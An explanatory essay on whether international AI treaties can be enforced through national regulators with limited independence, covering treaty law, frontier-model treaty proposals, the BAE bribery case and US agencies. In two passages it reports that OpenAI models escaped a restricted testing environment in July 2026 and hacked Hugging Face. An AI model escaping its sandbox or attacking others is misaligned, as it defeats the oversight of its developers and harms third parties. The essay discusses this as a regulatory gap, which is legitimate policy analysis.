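# Can an international AI treaty be enforced through a national regulator whose independence is limited?

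## What does it mean to enforce an AI treaty through a national regulator?

In an international AI treaty, governments promise one another to limit or supervise how people on their territory develop and use artificial intelligence. The hardest promises concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at a given time. Private companies build most of these models but do not sign treaties, so each government needs a way to make its companies comply. Usually it relies on a national regulator, a domestic agency that applies the treaty's rules to companies and other developers. Governments already handle aviation safety, nuclear material and ozone-depleting chemicals in roughly this way.

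Enforcing an AI treaty through a national regulator means that the other parties depend on an agency that they neither appoint nor pay, and that may take instructions from the government whose compliance is at issue. They rely on it for verification, which means gathering and checking evidence on whether developers and states are following the rules, and for enforcement, which means imposing consequences that stop or penalize violations. A country can have one without the other. For example, its agency may know which company broke the rules and do nothing about it.

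### From treaty text to company

Suppose a treaty has one rule, that developers must test any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations before releasing it. This limit is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train or run a model above which a rule applies.

The treaty rule would probably read something like "each party shall ensure that no developer under its jurisdiction releases such a model untested". The host state, where the regulated activity takes place, owes this duty to the other parties. Depending on the drafting, the duty is what international lawyers call an obligation of result or an obligation of conduct. Under an obligation of result, one untested release puts the state in breach. An obligation of conduct requires the state to make a serious effort to prevent such releases by passing a law, funding an agency and pursuing offenders, so a violation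 by a company does not by itself put the state in breach. Governments have good reason to prefer an obligation of conduct, since none of them can guarantee the behaviour of every firm. But it leaves the other parties arguing about whether the effort was serious, and the regulator holds most of the evidence.

The host state then has to turn its promise into domestic law. In some countries a ratified treaty becomes national law directly, while in others, such as Britain, parliament has to pass a statute. The difference probably matters little for a rule like this one, because a one-line duty on states doesn't give any official the right to enter a building or fine anybody. Someone still has to specify who counts as the developer when one firm trains a model and another sells it, whether later rounds of training add to the total, which tests are good enough, and what happens to a company that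 skips them.

Someone also has to define "release", and a government could use that definition to make the rule ineffective without contradicting the treaty's text. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to New York Times reporting cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the breach fell into a gray area for enforcement because the European Union's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A treaty rule that applied only at release would have the same gap.

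Once the statute is in place, the regulator issues guidance and the company counts its compute, runs its tests and files its reports. If the company skips a required test, it breaks domestic law and answers to the regulator. Under the treaty, foreign governments ordinarily have a claim only against the host state, not the company, and only if that state failed in its own duty. A complaint from abroad therefore has to pass from the foreign government to the host government, and then to the regulator, before it reaches the company.

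### The regulator's five tasks

An example helps to separate a regulator's tasks. A hypothetical company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses them to train a model for 29 days (about 2.5 million seconds) at 40% of their full capacity. The training takes about 10^26 operations in total, which is right at the threshold.

The regulator begins by collecting declarations in which the company reports how many chips it used, for how long, and the total computation. This is mostly clerical work that even a timid agency can do. But the company can easily cheat, because a false declaration would still look in order. If it reports 35% chip utilization when the true figure was 40%, the total drops to about 8.8 × 10^25, which puts the model below the threshold, so no test is required.

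The agency inspects to find out whether the declaration is true. Its staff might compare the training logs with the electricity bills, visit the data centre, or test the model themselves. To do this, the agency needs a legal right of entry and engineers who understand what they are inspecting.

The regulator then judges whether the facts amount to a violation. Logs won't settle every question, such as whether failed training runs count towards the total, or whether a two-day test of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks was a real test. Reasonable people could answer either way, so this is the step that a minister or a company can most easily influence. A lenient reading made at someone's request looks much like one that an official reached honestly.

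Punishing covers fines, orders to withdraw a model and, in serious cases, prosecution. It is the part of enforcement that makes the agency enemies. A fine has to reflect what the company gained by being first to market, or the company may treat it as a cost of doing business.

The last task, reporting abroad, means telling the other parties or a treaty body what the agency found. Unlike the other tasks, it has a foreign audience, and an honest report may embarrass the agency's own government. The agency may also have legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as trade secrets and military security, and can apply them too broadly. A regulator could do all its domestic work well and still report nothing to its treaty partners, who would be unable to distinguish it from a regulator that never investigated.

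A country can divide this work among several bodies. Courts often do the judging, and a foreign ministry may control what goes abroad. An outside body can also take over part of the work. For example, a treaty could create an international inspectorate that uses its own staff and instruments to check compliance, while domestic courts keep the power to punish.

### What a regulator can lack

People who call a regulator "weak" may mean that it lacks independence, power or incentive. Independence is the ability to decide a case against the wishes of someone with a stake in it. Power is the legal authority, money, staff and technical knowledge needed to act on the decision. Incentive is a reason to pursue the case at all.

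American chip controls are a small example of a regulator lacking independence. The US Commerce Department administers the limits on which AI chips companies may sell to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played down differences with the Commerce Secretary over those limits, saying that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is normal for a government department, but a department that follows the president's instructions could hardly hold back an untested AI model that he wanted released.

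The European AI Office's more visible problem is its lack of power. When it took charge of enforcing the AI Act in August 2026, its AI safety unit had only about 40 people, according to a count Uuk cites.

As an example of doubtful incentive, the same newsletter reports that the European Commission's leaders had yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation, given what it might cost Europe if other countries did not follow. A treaty could ease that worry, since the other countries would have made the same promise. But it could also create a new one, because the people a strict regulator protects may live mostly abroad, while the jobs and tax revenue it puts at risk are at home.

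These deficits need different remedies. Hiring more staff will not help an agency whose minister can stop the case, and a director with a secure term can do little if no one at the agency can read a training log.

A regulator's independence can be formal or actual. Formal independence is legal protection from instruction, dismissal or budget pressure, and anyone can look it up in a statute. Actual independence is how far an agency can in practice decide against the wishes of the government or industry. It is much harder to observe because it only shows when the agency and somebody powerful want different things. A long run without open conflict might mean that the government respects the agency, or that the agency has stopped proposing things the government would refuse. The head of a formally protected agency may defer to the government in the hope of a ministerial post, while a technical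 office inside a ministry may enjoy years of freedom because no politician cares about its work. Freedom of that kind seems unreliable for frontier AI, because politicians already care a great deal about it.

It also matters whom the agency is independent from. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator is steered towards the interests of those it regulates, and it doesn't require bribery. Staff may come from the companies and expect to go back, or the agency may have only the companies to learn from about what a proper test looks like. An agency under tight political control can be free of capture and strict with companies until the politicians in charge want something else. One that is well shielded from ministers can still drift towards the industry, partly because no one else is paying attention. The two kinds of dependence merge where the government owns part of the developer, buys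 its models for the army or treats it as a national champion.

Which kind does more damage depends on who is breaking the treaty. A company-level violation is a developer's breach that its government has not ordered or approved. The company that wrote 35% instead of 40% committed this kind of violation, and its government may object as much as anyone. A state-level violation is a breach that the government orders, runs or protects. For example, a defence ministry might train a model in a military data centre and release it to its forces untested, or tell a contractor to skip the test. A company-level violation becomes a state-level one if the government protects it, as when ministers learn of the false declaration and order the regulator to drop the case.

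A regulator with no independence from its government may handle violations by companies well, as long as that government wants the treaty kept. But it is very unlikely to expose violations by the government itself. Legal independence might not help much with those, since civilian regulators often have no right to enter military sites. Foreign governments will find it hard to tell whether a company or the government is responsible, because in both cases they see an untested model and a silent regulator.

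### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No existing treaty sets verified limits on frontier models. The Council of Europe has a binding convention on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On frontier models, governments have so far produced a joint appeal, an agreement to set up an incident-reporting channel, and loosely worded summit statements.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026), the leaders of Norway, Finland and other countries asked UN member states to consider founding an international body that would write standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once models cross certain levels of capability. They also called for shared reporting of serious incidents, and for companies to adopt mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators given enough access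 to assess the risks.

The list published that day has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. It includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, home to the leading developers, are missing, as are Britain, France, India and Japan, though the call remains open for others to join.

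The appeal is modest when compared with the five tasks. Its phrase "enable verification" could mean anything from sending inspectors to publishing a manual. It proposes no penalties, and it calls testing mandatory without naming who would compel it, though national regulators presumably would. Even so, the US government objects, but Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, promised to keep seeking an international agreement.

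The United States and China meanwhile held their first dialogue on AI in September, during a round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026". The Chinese text, compared with the fact sheet in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" and gives the date as "in November 2026". The Associated Press judged that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs,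 in a report ABC News carried as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

An incident channel comes closest to the task of reporting abroad, but neither government's sentence about the channel defines an incident or commits anyone to report one. Each side apparently decides for itself when to report, so the channel should work better for accidents that both want to contain than for violations that one would rather hide.

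Before the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The imaginary treaty rule above also covers such testing, but exchanging practices doesn't oblige anyone to use them. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. Trump then told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

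Bessent gave the most specific statement a day later. According to AsiaOne, he said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work. The agreement is also a promise about what armies do, so any breach would be by a state, and a civilian regulator of AI companies would have no part in policing it.

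It is unclear whether the November dialogue was held as a separate meeting. The Korea Times took the date in the fact sheet to refer to the Shenzhen summit, where the leaders discussed the subject. No report of a separate session of officials seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariff cuts and the trade truce still to settle.

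## Do treaties require regulators to be independent?

Most treaties do not require regulators to be independent, and international law has no general rule that they must be. Each government can usually organise its agencies as it likes, but it answers to other states for the result. A treaty can require independence, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does in mild terms, and some proposals for frontier models would depend heavily on independent national agencies.

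### The state answers for its agency

The basic rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 26, parties must carry out their treaties in good faith. Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its domestic law to justify a failure to do so. In the earlier example, a company understated its chip use to stay below the compute threshold. If the regulator couldn't check the declaration because parliament had never given it a right to enter data centres, the host state could not use that gap in its law as a defence against the other parties.

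The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out whose conduct counts as the state's in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 4, anything a state organ does is an act of the state, whether the organ is a ministry, court, provincial office or AI regulator. This is true even if an official disobeyed instructions. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice treats Article 4 as customary law, which binds states without their signing anything. A private company's conduct is usually not the state's unless the state directs or controls it.

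Under the rule about state organs, a state is in breach if its regulator decides not to pursue the company when the treaty required a serious effort. This is true even if the regulator has every legal protection and no minister could have ordered otherwise. The regulator's independence is no better a defence than a lack of powers would be. The general law therefore gives a government some reason to keep control over its regulator, since it will have to answer for the regulator's mistakes.

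These rules assign blame but don't help anybody establish the facts. A foreign government may have satellite pictures of the data centre and press reports about the new model, but it needs the training logs and the regulator's file, which are in the host state. General international law gives it no right to see them or to send an inspector.

In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain could not prove who had laid them. The International Court of Justice held that because a state controls its own territory, a victim may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence. It concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because it watched the strait closely. A government might similarly argue that a host state must have known about a data centre that draws as much power as a town. But outsiders could not easily infer that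 a company had understated how hard its chips were running. The court also hears only disputes that both sides have agreed to submit, either in advance or for that case. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given one.

### The Council of Europe's clause

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Article 26 of its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires each party to set up or name at least one body to oversee compliance. The party must ensure that such bodies "exercise their duties independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need.

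According to paragraph 142 of the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), oversight bodies should be "functionally independent", with enough distance from the relevant people in the executive and the legislature. The same paragraph allows, for example, oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI. Under paragraph 141, each government can decide whether to adapt an existing body or create a new one. Paragraph 143 treats powers, expertise and resources as safeguards of independence, and paragraph 144 covers cooperation where several authorities share the work.

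An inspectorate inside a ministry can provide real oversight if it has its own head, its own files and a rule that the minister stays out of individual cases. These paragraphs require none of those safeguards, and they don't specify who appoints or dismisses the head or who sets the budget. By contrast, EU data protection law requires "complete independence", and the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to separate the regulator's functions from those of bodies that promote nuclear energy. Under the AI convention, a government could put a small unit in its digital ministry, tell it to be impartial, and plausibly argue that it had complied.

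Paragraph 142 also concerns distance from politicians and does not mention industry, although the word "impartially" in Article 26 may partly cover it. The paragraph therefore does little to prevent regulatory capture, a serious omission for frontier models. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that a few companies control much of the computing power, money and expertise. Governments therefore risk depending on those companies for the evidence they need to regulate them.

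Article 26's second paragraph further limits the body's job to overseeing the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", and the parties have a lot of choice about what to give effect to. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For other private companies, a government may apply the main chapters or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration that it can amend at any time. If a government chooses weak measures, even an independent regulator will have little to oversee in those companies.

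The convention also exempts national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most of what the company in the example did, training a model and preparing it for release, would probably be exempt. The exception for testing might bring the OpenAI models that broke out of a test in July 2026 under the convention, but someone would have to show that their hack of a company could interfere with human rights or democracy.

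Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for security and for most private activity to limit the convention's effect, and traces them to a bargain. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, wanted flexibility, above all about private companies. The European Commission and many EU governments preferred a loose text with many parties to a strict one with few. They could accept a loose text because the EU's own AI Act would bind them anyway. Civil society groups asked for independent oversight mechanisms. The final text includes the word "independently" but leaves the parties a great deal of discretion over what it requires.

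The convention gives a party little recourse if it suspects that another party's oversight body is a sham. Each government must report on its implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that, to a Conference of the Parties made up of the governments themselves. The oversight body has no separate channel under the convention for disagreeing with its government's report. The conference's recommendations are not binding. Under Article 29, parties settle disputes by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, so neither side can force the other before a court or an arbitrator. A party can also leave the convention on a little over three months' notice.

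No government has yet had to defend its oversight body in that forum. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and by the end of 2025 more than a dozen states, including the United States, and the European Union had signed it, but it was not in force. It takes effect more than three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe members. Governments then have up to two years to submit their first reports, so none is due before 2028.

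### What the frontier treaty proposals ask

Researchers and campaigners have proposed treaties for frontier models that are stricter about AI than the Council of Europe's, but these proposals vary widely in what they expect of a national agency. In practice, those expectations depend on who inspects, who decides and who punishes under each treaty.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, relies heavily on national agencies. Its first phase is a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. According to *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique that looks at how the plan might fail in China, independent national agencies would enforce the moratorium together with corporate oversight and a treaty. In a later briefing, ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, says governments would turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators. The institutes are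 public bodies that several governments set up from 2023 to study and test advanced models. As regulators, they would oversee developers whose models pass certain compute thresholds and benchmarks of general intelligence, and would enforce safety standards on them.

In that design, one national body inspects, decides and punishes. This is simple, and a single agency with real authority could act quickly. But if the agency gives way to its government, all three tasks are compromised. The plan's later phase adds an international commission and a tribunal, which could provide a second opinion but would still need evidence from inside the country.

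Under the plan, the authorities could call on a developer or a provider of computing power to shut a model down in an emergency. A reader who commented on the plan's announcement pointed out that a company might hesitate because a shutdown would be costly. The reader suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly, and letting companies sue for damages if a shutdown was unnecessary. That would help if a company was reluctant, but not if the regulator's minister wanted the model left running.

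*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Above a compute threshold, developers would face audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The paper's review of auditing suggests that public institutes should run the sensitive tests, which need access to a model's inner workings, while private firms check security and governance under public supervision.

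In a network of institutes, the others can outvote or embarrass a weak one, but they may lack the access to check its work. Scholefield and colleagues note that institutes would probably have to recognise one another's results, because the tests that need the deepest access and security clearance may only be possible for the institute in the developer's own country. The other parties would then be relying on that home institute for the most dangerous models. They would also be accepting its judgement rather than a simple pass or fail, since Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

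Much would then depend on whether the home institute or the network as a whole could order a pause. A government that controls its institute can block the order if the institute has to agree, and even if the network can decide without it, the home government still has to make the company obey. Scholefield and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership of the network essential, but in early 2025 China had no official national institute, only five institutions that between them did similar work. They also want the treaty to cover military models, which would put a civilian institute in conflict with its own defence ministry.

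A third proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, almost does without the national regulator. It accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Each party would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the earlier example. It would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which could refuse or pause them. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility that the agency monitored continuously. The agency could use its own inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, and could rerun declared workloads at its own site to check the declarations. Measurements like these might well have exposed the false figure for chip use.

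A council of 15 governments would decide the hard cases. It could order a challenge inspection of a suspected site with eight votes, and the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would all have seats, but none would have a veto. If the council found a violation, it could require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" by other states, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. As a last resort, states could also take such action based on credible evidence of their own.

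Article IX of the draft provides for a domestic agency that would keep in touch with researchers, penalize those who did forbidden research, and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. The article doesn't require the agency to be independent. Verification hardly depends on its independence, because auditors from the international agency could work inside high-risk organisations and interview researchers directly. A timid domestic agency might let an offender off, but it would find it harder to keep the offence secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a related proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives the reason for such designs. Verification would be central to its coalition, led by the United States and China, because the parties do not trust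 one another.

Politics would still enter through the council, however, because its members would vote as their governments told them. Finding eight votes for an inspection in the United States or China could be hard, and the inspected state would have a say over which inspectors came. The draft describes itself as illustrative and acknowledges that it was written without much expertise in international law. It is also by far the most demanding of these proposals, and governments that have so far agreed only to discuss AI incidents seem far from accepting permanent foreign monitoring of their data centres.

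In the most recent proposal, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that states can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be "verified, reported, and independently audited". Independence here applies to the audit. But an auditor can be independent of the developer without being independent of the government, and a violation by a state calls for an auditor who is independent of both.

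### The BAE case

Whether an independence clause holds when compliance would hurt a state's interests is partly an empirical question, and the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 is a well-documented case from outside AI. The Convention requires its parties to make bribing foreign officials a crime. Article 5 leaves investigation and prosecution to each country's own rules, but forbids them from being influenced by the national economic interest, "the potential effect upon relations with another State", or the identity of the people or companies involved. The official commentary adds that prosecutors should act on professional motives, free of improper political influence. Article 5 doesn't prescribe how to set up a prosecutor's office, but it does limit the reasons on which decisions can be based, which is arguably closer to actual independence than a rule about appointments would be.

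In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and corruption, began investigating BAE Systems, the country's largest arms manufacturer. The investigation concerned alleged bribery in the Al-Yamamah contracts, under which Britain had sold military aircraft to Saudi Arabia since the 1980s. BAE denied wrongdoing. In late 2005 the company urged the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, to have the investigation stopped, arguing that it would harm relations with Saudi Arabia and endanger a large export contract. Ministers also warned of damage. The Serious Fraud Office continued anyway, so at that point it was still acting independently.

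In 2006, when investigators were about to gain access to Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives threatened to end cooperation against terrorism and to break off talks on buying Typhoon fighter jets. Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote to the Attorney General about the danger to national security. The British ambassador to Saudi Arabia told the office's director, Robert Wardle, that British lives were at risk. On 14 December 2006 Wardle ended the Saudi part of the investigation.

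The government argued that the decision rested on security, not on any of the three reasons Article 5 forbids. If Saudi Arabia stopped sharing intelligence, terrorists might succeed in attacks that Britain would otherwise have prevented. Article 5 doesn't mention national security, and the government could argue that no state would have signed away the right to protect its people's lives. The Attorney General also doubted that a prosecution would succeed. The security argument is serious because the threat was real and the intelligence was valuable. But the harm to security would have resulted from harm to relations with another state, which prosecutors had to disregard under Article 5. If a government may treat damaged relations as a security matter, a foreign state can block a prosecution despite Article 5 by threatening serious enough harm.

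Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and Campaign Against Arms Trade, took the matter to court. In April 2008 the High Court ruled for them, holding that the director had given in to a threat without doing enough to resist it. In July the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously reversed the ruling. The judges held that prosecutors have wide discretion and that the director had lawfully weighed the public interest in prosecuting against the risk to life. Baroness Hale, one of the judges, found it "extremely distasteful" that an independent official should have to yield to threats, but agreed with the result.

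The judges declined to settle what Article 5 meant, partly because Parliament had never made it part of British law and the OECD had its own working group to monitor the convention. The director had also told the court that he would have made the same decision even if he had thought it contrary to Article 5, so the judges considered that its meaning didn't affect the outcome. The court could therefore uphold his decision without finding that Britain had complied with the treaty.

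The system worked formally, since Wardle made the decision himself and no minister overruled him. His office was independent enough to withstand a company's commercial arguments for a year, but he then stopped the case on security advice he could not check. A regulator of frontier AI would be more exposed to such pressure than a fraud prosecutor, because governments already treat the leading models as security assets. A treaty could give the regulator some protection by stating whether security is a valid reason to drop a case and by requiring someone outside the government to review the security claim. The large AI powers would probably strongly oppose outside review.

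The OECD's Working Group on Bribery, in which the parties review one another, could not reopen the case. It expressed serious concerns in January 2007, began a special review that March, and published a harsh report in October 2008. The group pressed Britain to strengthen the fraud office's independence and replace its outdated bribery laws, and warned that British companies might otherwise face closer scrutiny from business partners and development banks. Parliament passed a new Bribery Act in 2010, which also ended the need for the Attorney General's consent to such prosecutions. The Saudi investigation never resumed in Britain. The US Justice Department brought its own case against BAE, which pleaded guilty in 2010 and paid a $400 million fine. The charges concerned false statements and breaches of arms export rules, partly connected with the Saudi sales, and did not include bribery.

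## How independent are the American, Chinese and European AI authorities?

None of the bodies that test or supervise frontier models in the United States, China or the European Union has firm legal protection from political leaders. The American testing centre moved closer to the White House during 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China is an office of the Communist Party as well as the state, and the EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. They differ more in what they can force companies to do. The Chinese and European authorities have broad legal powers. The American centre has almost none, although its parent department took two models off the market in June 2026.

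### American law after Trump v. Slaughter

For about a century, Congress's standard way to keep a regulator at some distance from the president was to put several commissioners in charge, draw them from both parties, give them long fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for serious failings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, had such rules since its start in 1914. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of any failing, and Slaughter sued.

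On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the fact that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person. Roberts argues that a president cannot carry out the laws alone, so other officials do it on his behalf, and he can answer for their work only if he can dismiss them. Roberts finds the same view in the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and in a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster.

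The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that had upheld FTC members' protection from removal at will on the theory that the agency's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejects that theory. In his view, any agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases against them in-house and sues for penalties, so its members are the president's subordinates.

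Roberts also argues that independent agencies are less independent than they sound, and that voters no longer know whom to blame for their mistakes. An agency the president can't control still depends on Congress for its money and powers, and may just become more obedient to Congress. An AI commission protected from the president could still give in to pressure from a senator whose state had just won a large data centre.

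Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, replies that the Constitution leaves the matter open and that Congress and successive presidents had been building such agencies for about 140 years. She recalls the argument from 1935 that officials cannot be relied on to resist someone who can dismiss them at will. Other safeguards also fail once the president has that power over commissioners. A rule on party balance, for instance, means little if he can remove everyone from the other party, and the FTC was down to two members, both Republicans. Sotomayor lists the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies now likely to lose their protection. But she concedes that presidents always had other ways to influence these agencies, such as choosing the chair and shaping the budget, so their formal independence was only partial even under the old rules.

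In *Slaughter* the majority left open whether governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, might keep their protection from removal, because the bank follows a tradition dating from the early republic. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, five justices refused to let Trump remove the governor Lisa Cook while her lawsuit continued. He had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denies. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the majority thought the bank probably belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power. It also held that a governor must get notice and a chance to respond before any removal. The ruling is interim, and Trump could try again with a proper procedure.

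A new AI agency could hardly claim the central bank's exception, since it would have no comparable history. Congress could still create an AI commission, but if the commission could write rules, decide cases and fine companies, the president could dismiss its members at will. The majority distinguished such work from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only help Congress to legislate. A body that only measured models and reported to Congress might therefore have leaders whom the president could not dismiss at will. It is unclear whether it could also enter a data centre without the owner's consent, because inspectors with a right of entry would closely resemble the FTC's investigators. The president would probably also be responsible for reporting to a treaty body abroad, given his role in foreign affairs.

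A treaty could not restore the protection, because American courts do not let treaties override the Constitution. The United States therefore could not validly promise its partners a regulator with both enforcement powers and secure tenure. Existing agreements have the same problem, including the EU data transfer agreement, which relies partly on the FTC. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), expects policy at agencies like the FTC to change more from one administration to the next. A treaty partner might then deal with a strict American regulator for four years and a lenient one after that.

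Career staff could provide some continuity, because civil service law protects most of them from dismissal. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, warns that this protection is shrinking too. The government has moved tens of thousands more positions into a category that lacks it.

### The American testing centre

*Slaughter* did not affect the body that tests frontier models, because its leaders never had legal protection from removal. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

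In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and dismissed him within days. He had most recently worked at Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. His replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of its parent institute was filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

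The White House has taken a larger part in running the centre. In the spring Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the cyber director Sean Cairncross, to manage it with him. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Former officials told the Associated Press, in the report ABC News carried, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

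Some critics fear that the centre's findings could be softened to please the industry. Others think being close to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could be right. The centre might get a dangerous model delayed if the president wanted that, and otherwise stay quiet about the danger.

The clearest sign of trouble so far is that the centre has stopped publishing. In June, *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praised its public research comparing Chinese models with American ones, including work on security flaws. By August, members of Congress were asking why its reports on how safely AI systems performed no longer appeared. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether its tests got worse, but foreign governments would need to read its work to use it.

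The centre cannot compel a company to do anything, so it relies on agreements like those it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

### Voluntary tests and an export ban

A US executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly responsible for designing classified tests. CISA had lost a third of its staff under Trump and had no Senate-confirmed head.

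The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August without publishing the document or the measures it would use, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the tests concern models' ability to hack. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the text was still secret in September. Some secrecy makes sense, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass. But a treaty partner would have to accept the results of unknown tests run by agencies that answer to the president.

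In practice the government also had a far stronger tool in export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it allowed the models back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Export controls are meant for goods and technology that leave the country, but they can in effect stop sales at home too, because a company that sells a model online cannot easily tell which users are abroad or hold foreign passports.

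The episode shows that the American government can stop a frontier model within days, without a new law or a specialised regulator. It is much harder to judge whether the decision was sound. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had raised safety concerns about the company with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. That points to a real safety problem. Yet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had openly shown disdain for Anthropic and declared it a "supply chain risk" after it refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. An assessment by an agency with no stake in that quarrel would have helped outsiders judge the decision. The testing centre could hardly provide one, because it belonged to the department that imposed the controls.

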